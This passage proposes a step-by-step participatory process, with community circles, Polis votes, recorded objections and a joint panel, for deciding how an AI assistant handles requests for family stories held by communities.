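This step could fail if the company invited only communities it already worked with. It could also fail inside a circle, where the niece who wants the story told freely may keep quiet in front of her aunts. She should be able to give a statement privately to whoever compiles the list.

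Next, an independent organisation puts the statements on Polis for 2,000 of the assistant's users. Voters control their own votes and can add statements, but the organisation controls moderation, so it should publish what it removes and ask a circle before changing the circle's words. It should also show the circles' statements to everyone, as a survey would, because Polis might otherwise show unfamiliar ones to very few people. Even so, participants may vote without understanding the problem. Suppose 84 per cent want the assistant to send people to the family, but only 38 per cent want it to do so when the story is already public.

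The results then go back to the circles, which can decide what to propose next but cannot change the votes. The woman whose family story ended up on the museum's website might realise that many voters took "public" to mean that the family had agreed. Her circle could write a clearer statement and ask for a second vote. But people are good at explaining away results they dislike, so the members of each circle could write down, before they see the votes, what result would make them reconsider.

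A record-keeper chosen by the circles then lists the remaining objections. Each objector controls how her objection is worded and decides whether to attach her name. The niece might write that a relative raised in another city has nobody to ask. Her family may recognise her even without a name, so she might prefer to word the objection more broadly or leave it out. Objections could also be listed and then ignored, so whoever makes the decision should have to answer each one.

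Finally, a panel of ten decides on the general norm. The circles and the company each appoint five members, and a proposal needs four votes from each side, so any two members on one side can block it. The company has to say beforehand what the assistant will do if the panel cannot agree, because otherwise it would carry on as before. Sending people to the family would be the easier default to reverse, although it would favour panel members who already wanted that rule. The family, not the panel, would still decide whether to release its own story.

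Five appointees from three communities cannot speak for thousands of others, so any community should be able to ask for an exception or a review. The company could also break its promise unless it had signed a contract. And it might adopt the norm in good faith and still train a model that doesn't follow it, so the panel would need to test the finished assistant by asking it for some stories.
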